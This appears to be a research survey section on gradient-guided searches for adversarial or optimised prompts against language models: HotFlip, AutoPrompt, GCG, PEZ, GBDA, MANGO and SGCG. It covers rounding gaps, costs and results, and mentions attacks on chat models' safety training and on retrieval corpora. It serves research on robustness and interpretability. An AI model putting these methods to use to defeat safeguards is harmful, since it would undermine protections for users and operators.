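An attacker limited to real tokens can still use the gradient to guess which replacements to try. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate of how every single-token replacement at every position would change the loss. These estimates are rough because replacing a token moves the input vector a long way, so practical methods use them only to choose a shortlist of candidates, then run the model on each one. This saves most of the work when very few tokens would help, but much less when many would.

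### Millions of possible changes at each step

There are V^L possible prompts of L tokens. With 20 tokens from Qwen's table, that is about 8 × 10¹⁰⁷ prompts, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. The usual approach is to start with some prompt, replace one token, keep the replacement if the loss falls, and repeat.

Each step then has L(V − 1) possible changes, or about 5 million for the 20-token prompt. On a machine that could test 100 prompts per second, trying them all would take about 14 hours per step, and a search may need hundreds of steps. Fort's token attack on pythia-70m was practical because the model was tiny and the search tried replacements at only one position at a time.

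### Scoring every replacement with one matrix product

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every replacement without trying any of them. Suppose the prompt contains token u, and g = ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector at that position. If the loss kept changing at its initial rate all the way from e_u, the embedding of u, to e_v, the embedding of v, the replacement would change it by

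L(e_v) − L(e_u) ≈ (e_v − e_u)·g

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived this estimate using one-hot vectors. Replacing u with v changes u's entry from 1 to 0 and v's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient for v's entry minus the gradient for u's. The input vector is the one-hot vector times the embedding table, so these gradients are e_v·g and e_u·g. Their difference is (e_v − e_u)·g, which is the same estimate obtained by working with the embeddings directly.

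Only e_v differs from one replacement to another. Multiplying the embedding table (V rows by d columns) by the gradients at all positions (d rows by L columns) gives e_v·g for every token at every position. Subtracting the current token's value from every entry in its column then gives the estimates. For Qwen3.8-27B, the matrix product takes about 1.27 billion multiplications per position, roughly 5% of those in a forward pass.

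In the earlier toy vocabulary, the input was A = (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient there was g = (0.5, −0.3). A's own score is 0.44, which gives these estimates:

| Replacement for A | e_v·g | Predicted change in loss | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.12 | −0.56 | 0.99 |
| C | −0.55 | −0.99 | 1.82 |
| D | 0.20 | −0.24 | 1.70 |

Gradient descent moved almost straight toward B, but the formula ranks C higher. The loss initially falls slightly more slowly toward C, but C is nearly twice as far away, and the formula assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate over the whole distance.

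Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that read news reports one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. To raise the loss, they chose the replacements with the largest predicted increase. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto's centenary changed the classifier's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When the search could change at most 10% of the characters, it produced wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts.

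Defenders can also use this formula. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find replacement tokens for a model's written reasoning that would most harm a second model trained on that text without permission.

### The error from curvature

The formula is the first term of a Taylor expansion. If δ = e_v − e_u and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at e_u, the true change is

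L(e_v) − L(e_u) = δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms when δ is small

The second term measures how the slope changes over the step. Doubling the step doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so an estimate that works for a small step can fail badly for a large one.

An example is the one-dimensional loss L(x) = −x + 2x², with the current token at x = 0, where the slope is −1. For a token at 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.1, and the loss falls by 0.08. For a token at 1, it predicts a fall of 1, but the loss rises by 1. The formula therefore ranks the token at 1 far above the one at 0.1. The loss is lowest at x = 0.25, and every token beyond 0.5 has a higher loss than the current one.

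Replacing a token is a large step because most tokens are far from even their nearest neighbour. Relative to the length of the embeddings, a typical replacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moves the vector about 3.5 times as far as the " bark" vector moved in the ModernBERT-large experiment. If the curvature were the same, the second term would be about 12 times as large.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, make the same objection to choosing a word from a single gradient. They illustrate it with a path that starts towards one token but bends towards another as the gradient changes. A method that recomputes the gradient after each small step can follow the bend, but its vector then spends most of the search between tokens. (The next section covers methods of this kind.)

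*GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make a model malfunction, instead limits the candidates to tokens near the current one, where the estimate should be more accurate. This would help only a little in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where moving to the nearest neighbour instead of a random token shortens the step by 18%, which would reduce the second term by about a third.

Strict limits on distance also leave few candidates. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level classifier of film reviews, they required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word, to preserve the meaning. With this limit and some grammatical restrictions, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than 1% of tokens have any neighbour with a similarity above 0.8.

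Another option is to calculate the second term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this in interpretability research, where the same formula estimates the effect of changing one of a model's internal vectors. The paper divides the size of the second term by the size of the first. A ratio well below 1 means the estimate is reliable, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the toy example, the ratio is 0.2 for the token at 0.1 and 2 for the token at 1.

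They found that the error comes mainly from the layers after the changed vector rather than from curvature at the point of the change. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local value, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that attackers still face the problem even though looking up an embedding is a linear operation, because the rest of the network lies between the input and the loss.

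Zhang and Wang's correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B when they split each change into five smaller steps. But it makes little sense for choosing tokens, because every candidate has its own δ and would need at least one extra backward pass. A forward pass with the candidate in place usually takes less compute and gives the exact loss.

### Shortlist, then check

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this kind of direct check to design prompts. They wanted to learn what BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks, already knew about tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a few adjustable tokens to each review, followed by a blank, and searched for tokens that made the model fill the blank with a word matching the correct label. Each step works as follows:

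1. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of examples to get the gradient at one adjustable position.
2. Score the whole vocabulary by dot product and keep the best k tokens, typically 10 or 100.
3. Run the model with each of the k tokens in place, on a different batch, and keep the one that works best.

The first two steps together take about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. The third takes k forward passes, but it checks the gradient's estimates against the actual loss. In the toy example, a shortlist of both tokens would lead to the right choice, because the check would show that the token at 1 raises the loss. The search can still miss a good token if the gradient leaves it off the shortlist.

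| Model | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

These accuracies are for film reviews. The best template for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, which a person would be unlikely to think of. On a test of factual knowledge, the search raised accuracy from 34.1%, the previous best for a single prompt, to 43.3%.

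A more recent comparison suggests that checking candidate tokens works better than following the gradient to a token. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) compared methods for designing classification prompts for GPT-2 Large and OPT-350M, using 16 training examples per class. One method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a later shortlist search that draws its candidates at random from the highest-ranked tokens. Another moved the prompt's vectors along the gradient and rounded them to the nearest tokens at every step.

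GCG was more accurate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-2 Large, it scored 67.0% at sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic, compared with 46.9% for the other method, and 87.6% on film reviews, compared with 85.0%. Both methods used gradients, so the difference comes from how they turned those gradients into tokens, although the checks may not account for all of it.

### What each kind of search costs

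The table gives the cost of a single step for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,304, the size that Fort used.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Try every single-token change | 1,006,060 | 0 |
| Try every token at one position | 50,303 | 0 |
| Accept the best gradient estimate unchecked | 1 | 1 |
| Check a gradient shortlist of 100 | 101 | 1 |
| Check 100 random tokens | 100 | 0 |

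A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The shortlist search is therefore nearly 10,000 times faster than trying every change, but about 3% slower than checking the same number of random tokens. The shortlist only has to be slightly better than a random sample to justify the extra time.

According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, a search that keeps the b best texts at each stage and makes r replacements needs on the order of br forward and backward passes if it uses gradient estimates. Testing every possible replacement would take on the order of brLV forward passes.

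Gradients can take longer to compute when the loss depends on many examples. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) studied passages that an attacker plants in a document collection so that a search system retrieves them. Most of the original method's running time went to accumulating gradients, one for every pairing of a query with the passage. They cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

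Gradient-free searches reduce the number of candidates in other ways. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) considered only the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 replacements for each word, and explored combinations with a tree search that concentrated on the changes that lowered the classifier's confidence most.

If either kind of search fails, a successful replacement may still exist. La Malfa and colleagues ruled one out for some film reviews. They calculated a distance within which no change to one word's vector could alter a small classifier's answer. For these reviews, that distance was larger than the whole embedding space, so no single-word replacement could change the answer. Such proofs are practical only for small networks.

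Candidate tokens can also come from the language model's own predictions. BEAST, a beam search, repeatedly extends a set of prompts with tokens that the model predicts are likely to come next and keeps the prompts with the lowest loss. The forward pass that computes a prompt's loss also gives the probabilities for the next token, so the search needs no backward passes.

### How well the scores rank real tokens

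Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared gradient-based rankings of replacement tokens with the replacements' true effects in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For interpretability, they searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the model's internal vectors, because such prompts help show what the direction represents.

For 50 directions, one experiment tested which new token replacements in prompts from earlier GCG searches increased the activation. Half of the replacements came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and half came from the model's own predictions.

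The tokens that helped were spread almost evenly through the top 1,024. But the largest improvements were concentrated among the highest-ranked tokens, which therefore accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. These large improvements matter most to an attacker who keeps only the best candidate at each step.

The gradient can still be useful as a filter despite the even spread. The test compared only the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, about 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among those the gradient ranked highly.

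The gradient also ranked many good tokens low. Among the replacements that the model suggested, improvements were most common at the top and bottom of the gradient ranking. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Part of this pattern may come from which tokens the model suggested, since a rank with more candidates will contain more improvements even if each candidate is no more likely to help. Still, a shortlist based on the gradient would have excluded the improvements at the bottom.

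Interpretability research has also tested the same formula, though on changes to internal vectors instead of tokens. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the formula's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, the paper's main finding is that these estimates beat an established method for identifying which parts of a network matter.

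The estimate's accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between the estimated and true rankings of effects (0.097, where 1 is perfect agreement). For one kind of change, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the true effect was negative, much as in the toy example.

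Some of the error may be correctable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another. If the gradient also misjudges the same tokens repeatedly, as the punctuation results suggest, a token search could learn to correct for this from the candidates it has already checked, since each has both an estimate and a true value.

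### When the gradient is worth computing

The value of a gradient-based shortlist depends on how rare good replacements are. If 1% of all tokens would lower the loss, 100 random tokens will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If choosing the 100 tokens from the shortlist raises the share to 3%, the probability rises to 95%. That gain is useful, but a random search would match it with a few more steps. But if only one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would lower the loss, 100 random tokens will include it less than 0.1% of the time.

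Effective prompts seem to be common enough to find by chance. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) used strings of random vocabulary tokens as prompts for classification and improved on a human baseline by about 10%. Choosing strings relevant to the task added less than one percentage point. A gradient search might still find better prompts.

Recovering a hidden text is close to the hard case for choosing tokens by gradient, because only one token is correct at each position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents SipIt, which reconstructs a prompt from a model's internal vectors one token at a time. It uses the gradient to move a vector, tests the nearest token, rules it out if it is wrong, and continues. In both Mistral-7B (about 32,000 tokens) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 128,000), SipIt recovered every text exactly while testing less than 0.25% of the vocabulary.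 Trying tokens in random order would mean testing half the vocabulary on average, at least 200 times as many tokens.

SipIt's frequent checks also save time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) compared SipIt with a method that keeps the vector continuous and chooses a token only at the end. SipIt took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 to 30.6 seconds for two versions of the other method. This test favours gradients because a solution certainly exists and can be recognised at once, whereas an attacker who wants a particular output has neither advantage.

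Cardoso and colleagues' main experiment falls between these cases. They tested several methods on 486 internal directions, giving each about 80 seconds of computing time per run. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56.4% of directions and BEAST, which uses no gradients, for 43.6%. GCG did better on directions in early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding about where the error comes from, because more of the network lies between the input and a target in a later layer. But the later directions may also be harder to activate for other reasons.

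The paper's own method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search, then chooses replacement tokens from the gradient shortlist half the time and from the model's predictions the other half. It beat GCG on 70.4% of directions and BEAST on 84.0%. ADAPT also keeps a more varied set of prompts than GCG, so mixing the two sources of candidates may explain only part of its lead.

Improving the gradient estimate seems to improve the search. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), another study of planted passages, averages the gradient over several versions of the passage with random tokens swapped in. Removing this step made the attack noticeably weaker. Researchers have also used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens in attacks on the safety training of chat models. In that setting, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that random replacements consistently did worse than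 those shortlisted by gradient.

The shortlist method can outperform a random token both because it uses the gradient to choose candidates and because it checks them to find the best one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares the best of 50 shortlisted tokens with one random token at the same position, which measures how much more damage a deliberate attack does than an accidental change. To isolate the effect of the gradient, it would need to compare with the best of 50 random tokens.

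These searches also change only one token at a time, a weakness that a better ranking would not fix. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from the same starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst results was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Each run settled on a prompt that none of the single-token replacements it tried could improve, even when other runs had found better prompts.

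## Optimising a continuous stand-in and rounding it back to text

An attacker can use gradient descent to adjust a continuous stand-in for the choice of token, rather than using gradients to rank token replacements, and then convert the result back to text. Researchers call this a relaxation. The loss before rounding can often be much lower than the loss on the rounded tokens. This gap is smaller if the method runs the model on real tokens, or something close to them, during the search, and if it tests each change before keeping it.

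### Free vectors, mixtures and distributions

A free vector has d coordinates, and the optimiser can set each of them to any value. The usual way to convert the result back to text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

A mixture is a weighted average of token embeddings:

x = Σᵥ wᵥeᵥ, with every wᵥ ≥ 0 and Σᵥ wᵥ = 1

*Beyond Hard Masks* (2026), a paper on generating text by gradual refinement, defines its continuous space as the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A real token has one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Attackers usually run gradient descent on V unrestricted scores z, one per token in the vocabulary, and convert them to weights with the softmax function, wᵥ = exp(zᵥ)/Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The simplest way to get back to text is to choose the token with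 the largest weight.

A mixture need not resemble any of its tokens. An equal mixture of 100 tokens whose embeddings are at right angles to each other has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. Different weights can also produce the same mixture, because there are many more tokens than coordinates. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, 53% A with 47% C gives the point (0.15, 0.34), and so does 71% B with 29% D. The model receives the same vector either way, but choosing the token with the largest weight gives A in the first case and B in the second.

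A probability distribution has the same V weights, but wᵥ is now the chance of choosing token v. The optimiser searches for a distribution whose sampled texts have a low average loss. The attacker then draws texts from it and tests them.

| Stand-in | What the optimiser adjusts | What the loss measures | Way back to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vector | d coordinates | The model's response to that vector | Nearest token |
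| Mixture | V weights | The model's response to the averaged vector | Largest weight |
| Distribution | V probabilities | The average loss over sampled tokens | Sampling and testing |

### The rounding gap

The rounding gap, the rise in loss when real tokens replace a continuous input, can be large even in a toy case with one position and two tokens. Let w be the weight of one token and 1 − w the weight of the other, and let the loss be

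L(w) = 1 − 4w(1 − w)

Either token alone has a loss of 1, and an equal mixture of the two has a loss of 0. When the weight w on one token is 0.9, the loss is 0.64 and its slope is +3.2, so gradient descent reduces w and moves away from the nearer token. It ends at w = 0.5, where rounding to either token raises the loss from 0 to 1, so a different rounding rule would not help.

In other cases, a good text exists but rounding doesn't find it. Suppose two positions have weights w₁ and w₂, and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If the weights start equal, gradient descent ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, where the loss is 0. Rounding both weights up gives a loss of 1, although rounding one up and the other down would give 0.

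These two causes add up:

rounding gap = (best token loss − continuous loss) + (rounded token loss − best token loss)

A better search can shrink only the second bracket. Researchers usually report only the total, because measuring the brackets separately would require an exhaustive search for the best token sequence.

Optimising the average loss over a distribution of texts avoids the gap in principle. In the one-position example, this average is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 for every w, so there is no false improvement. In general, if the tokens at each position are drawn independently, the average loss is linear in each position's probabilities when the other positions' probabilities are fixed, so some single text is always at least as good as the best distribution. However, computing the exact average takes V runs of the model even for one position.

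### Rounding after every step

Early methods for free vectors tried to limit the gap by rounding during the search. One approach rounds the vectors to their nearest tokens after every step, as in the previous section's comparison with GCG. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) points out that this search can get stuck if the nearest tokens are far apart and the step size is wrong. In the earlier two-dimensional example, rounding undid the first step, so every further step would start from A again.

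Their method, PEZ, keeps an unrounded copy. Each step works as follows:

1. Round each stored vector to its nearest token.
2. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the stored vectors, without rounding them.

After the last step, PEZ rounds the stored vectors once more. In the example, the model receives A for nine steps and then B, because the stored vector has entered B's region. PEZ combines the master-copy remedy from low-precision training with the straight-through rule. It doesn't check whether B has a lower loss than A. If B is worse, later gradients have to push the stored vector back out of B's region.

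Wen and colleagues used the method to design classification prompts for GPT-2 Large. The table gives accuracies, with news results for two and four training examples per topic.

| Prompt | Film reviews | News, two examples | News, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| Free vectors | 93.4% | 74.9% | 79.9% |

Free vectors were 4 to 6 points more accurate than tokens. On film reviews, two methods that round after every step scored 87.6% and 88.3%, so PEZ's stored copy gave no clear advantage on the model used for the search. But when Wen and colleagues moved the prompts to OPT-6.7B, PEZ prompts scored 72.4%, compared with 65.3% and 61.7% for the other two methods. Free vectors cannot be transferred between these models because the embedding spaces differ.

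Real tokens can even outperform free vectors when a prompt is optimised for one task and used for another. Wen and colleagues used the image-and-text model CLIP to find eight tokens that describe a picture, then gave them to the image generator Stable Diffusion. On one set of pictures, the generated images had a similarity of 0.70 to the originals with PEZ's tokens and 0.41 with free vectors, although CLIP and Stable Diffusion share a text encoder. Optimising the free vectors had probably raised CLIP's score through details that had little to do with the picture. PEZ is still used as a baseline, for example in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

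Rounding only at the end can lose the whole improvement. *EmbedGrad* (2025) started its free vectors at a written prompt and optimised them for a task. In every case, the best match by dot product was still the original token. The paper treats this as an advantage because the vectors keep their link to readable text, but an attacker who rounded them would get the starting prompt back.

### Measuring the gap in a reasoning model

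*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* tested in more detail why its optimised vectors stopped working after rounding. The researchers trained two vectors, e₁ and e₂, for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using different random seeds, and measured the loss along the line between them:

e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, with α from 0 to 1

The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could move slightly without raising it much. When the researchers rounded each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. This supports their explanation that rounding moves the vectors too far to keep the loss low.

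They then tried to make the vectors more tolerant by adding random noise during the search. The search reached a low loss even with noise that had a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per coordinate, ten times that of the values in the embedding table, but rounding still destroyed the effect. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of that size has a length of about 12.8, while a typical token embedding in this model has a length of about 1.3.

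Distance alone explains this only if the optimised vectors had grown so long that every token was far away. The direction of the change may matter more. Random noise spreads over thousands of coordinates, most of which may hardly affect the output, whereas moving to a token removes the component that the optimiser had tuned.

Rounding the vector every 300 steps did not help either. The loss fell again after each rounding, but the jump in loss at each rounding did not get smaller. Between roundings the model received the unrounded vector, so the loss did not penalise distance from the nearest token. The researchers also tried other distance measures and reducing the number of dimensions before rounding, without success.

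The interpolation and noise tests used ten examples and show only that the nearest token fails. The vector filled a single position, so running the model on each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would show whether any of them has the effect.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, a method that optimises a distribution over texts. GBDA stores a score Θᵢⱼ for every token j at every position i, and the softmax of the scores at each position gives the token probabilities there.

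Drawing a token is a jump from one choice to another, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA gets around this with random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can produce as g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. If one adds an independent g to each score and picks the token with the highest total, token j wins with exactly its softmax probability. Gumbel-softmax replaces this pick with a softmax:

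π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

The model receives the mixture Σⱼ π̃ᵢⱼeⱼ, and gradients pass through it to Θ. The temperature T controls how close the mixture is to a single token. Suppose two tokens have scores plus noise of 2.0 and 1.0, and the toy loss is 1 − 4w(1 − w).

| Temperature | Weight of the higher-scoring token | Toy loss | Change in weight per unit of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
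| 10 | 0.525 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 | 0.0005 |

At a high temperature, the optimiser works with mixtures of tokens, and the loss is deceptively low. At a low temperature, the loss is close to that of real text, but most samples give almost no gradient. Samples where two tokens nearly tie give a very large one, so the gradient varies a lot between samples.

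The noise discourages the optimiser from settling on a mixture. Without it, the softmax turns equal scores into an equal mixture at any temperature, and the toy loss is 0. With noise added to the same scores at T = 0.1, about 89% of samples put at least 90% of the weight on one token, where the loss is at least 0.64.

GBDA tries to make a classifier choose a wrong label, while penalising text that is unlikely under a language model and changes of meaning. After the search, it samples texts from the distribution and runs the classifier on each until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 94.2% to 2.5%. An established attack that replaced words without using gradients had reduced it to 10.6%.

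That 2021 result showed that gradient descent could work well on text. But the task was easier than forcing a model to produce a specific output, since any of three wrong labels counted as a success. Guo and colleagues say that some samples fail even after the optimiser reaches a low loss, so repeated sampling also raised the success rate.

### Fixing one token at a time

Rounding every position at once leaves no continuous positions to adjust if the loss rises. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) proposed MANGO, which rounds one position and then optimises the others again. In the two-position example, fixing w₁ at 1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. Gradient descent then moves w₂ from 0.5 to 0, and the loss returns to 0.

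MANGO uses softmax mixtures without Gumbel noise. In each round, it optimises the remaining mixtures and chooses the one with the highest entropy (the most spread-out weight) to round. Rounding that mixture probably does the most damage, so MANGO does it while many other positions can still compensate. It scores each candidate token by its current weight and by how well a move to that token would follow the negative gradient. It then runs the model on the best candidates and fixes the position to the one with the lowest loss.

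Gaiński and Bałazy plotted the loss during attacks on nine film reviews. Plain mixtures reached the lowest loss before rounding, but their loss rose sharply when the method rounded them all at once. GBDA's minimum loss was higher, with a much smaller gap between the loss before and after rounding. MANGO's loss rose with each rounding and fell again as the other positions adjusted, and it finished lowest of the three. So the loss before rounding was a poor guide to which method would produce the best text.

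They also attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts per task. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. In the two inference tasks, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the attack can change only one of the sentences.

| Task | Mixtures, all rounded at once | GBDA | MANGO | Best attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
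| News topics | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| Film reviews | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Business reviews | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| Inference, premise changed | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Inference, conclusion changed | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

MANGO beat rounding all at once on every task, and GBDA on all but one. The comparison somewhat favours MANGO and GBDA because they ran the classifier more often. MANGO ran it about 260 to 1,650 times per text and GBDA about 1,000 to 1,100 times, while rounding all at once ran it about 100 times. On the two kinds of review, simple word replacement without gradients did at least as well as any relaxation.

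GBDA's result of 12.9% on news is much weaker than the 2.5% that Guo and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Gaiński and Bałazy attacked texts from the classifier's own training data, which they describe as more challenging targets.

### Penalties and frequent checks

Another way to reduce the gap is to penalise spread-out mixtures. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, mixed the vectors of a word and its permitted substitutes, and used the entropy

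H(w) = −Σᵥ wᵥ log wᵥ

as the penalty. It is 0 for a single word and largest for an equal mixture. An attacker who wants a low loss would minimise L + αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

In the one-position example, an equal mixture has an entropy of 0.69, so either token alone has a lower total than the mixture once α exceeds 1.44. But the equal mixture remains a local minimum until α reaches 2, so gradient descent that has settled there will stay. Each token alone is also a local minimum for any α above zero, and raising α makes it harder to leave a bad one.

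Dong and colleagues used these mixtures to train classifiers, so their evidence is indirect. Against one word-replacement attack, a classifier trained on mixtures kept 61.6% accuracy without the penalty and 78.3% with the strongest penalty tested. Against another attack, a medium penalty worked best. Mixtures close to single words were evidently better substitutes for real replacements.

The relaxation also need not converge to single tokens if the search tests real tokens often enough. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, a method for recovering a hidden input from a model's output probabilities. SODA optimises softmax mixtures of tokens, starting from equal weights. It repeatedly shrinks the underlying scores towards zero, which pushes the mixtures away from single tokens. At every step, it runs the model on the highest-scoring tokens and stops if their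 loss is practically zero. If it gets stuck, it restarts from random scores.

| Model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 50,257 | 100% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

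The percentages are the share of random-token inputs recovered exactly. For TinyStories-33M, the average over all lengths up to ten was 79.5%, about four times that of the next-best method. Rounding can therefore work even when the model is given only mixtures throughout the search. As with SipIt, it helps that an exact solution is guaranteed to exist. But the success rate collapses when the input is a few tokens longer, and it falls faster with the larger vocabulary.

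### Searching for one prompt through a distribution

GBDA lowers the average loss over many texts, but an attacker needs only one good text. Wang and colleagues made that single text the target. Their method, Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG), keeps both the probabilities π and the random numbers ε that turn them into tokens, and minimises the loss of the resulting prompt:

minimise f(x) over π and ε, where x = argmax[log π − log(−log ε)]

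The formula applies at each position, and argmax means the token with the highest value. At each step, SGCG picks a position at random, updates its token probabilities using a gradient from a straight-through rule, and draws new random numbers for that position. It then runs the model on the prompt with the new token and keeps the changes only if the loss is the lowest among recent attempts. The model processes real tokens throughout, so the result needs no rounding.

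On the classification prompts described in the previous section, SGCG was more accurate than the shortlist method GCG in 8 of 12 comparisons. The differences were all under two percentage points except in sorting encyclopaedia entries with GPT-2 Large, where SGCG scored 70.8% and GCG 67.0%. Wang and colleagues also searched for prompts that force a model to output three random tokens. On Vicuna-7B, SGCG succeeded in 52.2% of cases, compared with 45.8% for GCG and 15.3% for a method that rounds free vectors after every step. On Llama-2, SGCG led GCG by only 1.4 points.

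Plain Gumbel-softmax did worse than GCG in 10 of the 12 classification comparisons. One of its two wins is doubtful because the paper reports two different accuracies for Gumbel-softmax with OPT-350M on encyclopaedia entries. One table gives 76.8%, higher than every other method, and another gives 54.6%, well below them.

Keeping only improvements appears to matter more than using the distribution. Without that rule, SGCG's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews and from 84.0% to 68.1% on product reviews, though it rose slightly on another set of film reviews. GCG, which has no continuous stand-in but tests its candidates, came much closer to the full method's accuracy. The distribution may still help in a long search, since on the encyclopaedia task GCG almost stopped improving after about 400 steps, while SGCG continued to find better tokens.

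### Poor searches and missing tokens

The gap also appears outside attacks. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that models that generate text by refining continuous vectors lose quality when they convert those vectors to tokens. *CoDAR* (2026) argues that rounding each position separately ignores how tokens depend on one another. Some recent work therefore uses a learned decoder instead, which reads the whole continuous sequence and produces fluent text.

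When text does worse than free vectors, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a poor search and how much from a lack of suitable tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for text that, when added to a prompt, would reproduce a change in a model's internal vectors that makes it answer in German. When the search used 20 free vectors instead of 20 tokens, it succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 28 of 30 with Qwen3-1.7B. For a change twice as strong, it succeeded on 28 and 21, and many of Qwen's failures were empty answers.

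The paper concludes that the search over tokens is the limitation. The free vectors show that some input has the desired effect, but they don't show that any sequence of 20 tokens does. Exhaustive search could settle this for a single position, but with Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, two positions already allow about 65 billion pairs.

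## What attacks on images show about discrete inputs

Digital images are discrete too, yet gradient attacks on them work very well. An attacker can change each pixel value in small steps, independently of the others, whereas replacing a token changes thousands of coordinates at once. Some developers have tried to protect image classifiers by making the steps coarser. This mostly hid the gradient without removing the inputs that fool the classifier, except on very simple pictures. Models that convert images into tokens from a finite list are also easy to attack, because the attacker can change the pixels before the conversion.

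### Many small changes that add up

A stored colour image usually has three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. If software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, they lie on a grid with a step of 1/255, or about 0.004. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 of these numbers. The number of possible images of that size is huge but finite, as is the number of possible texts of a given length.

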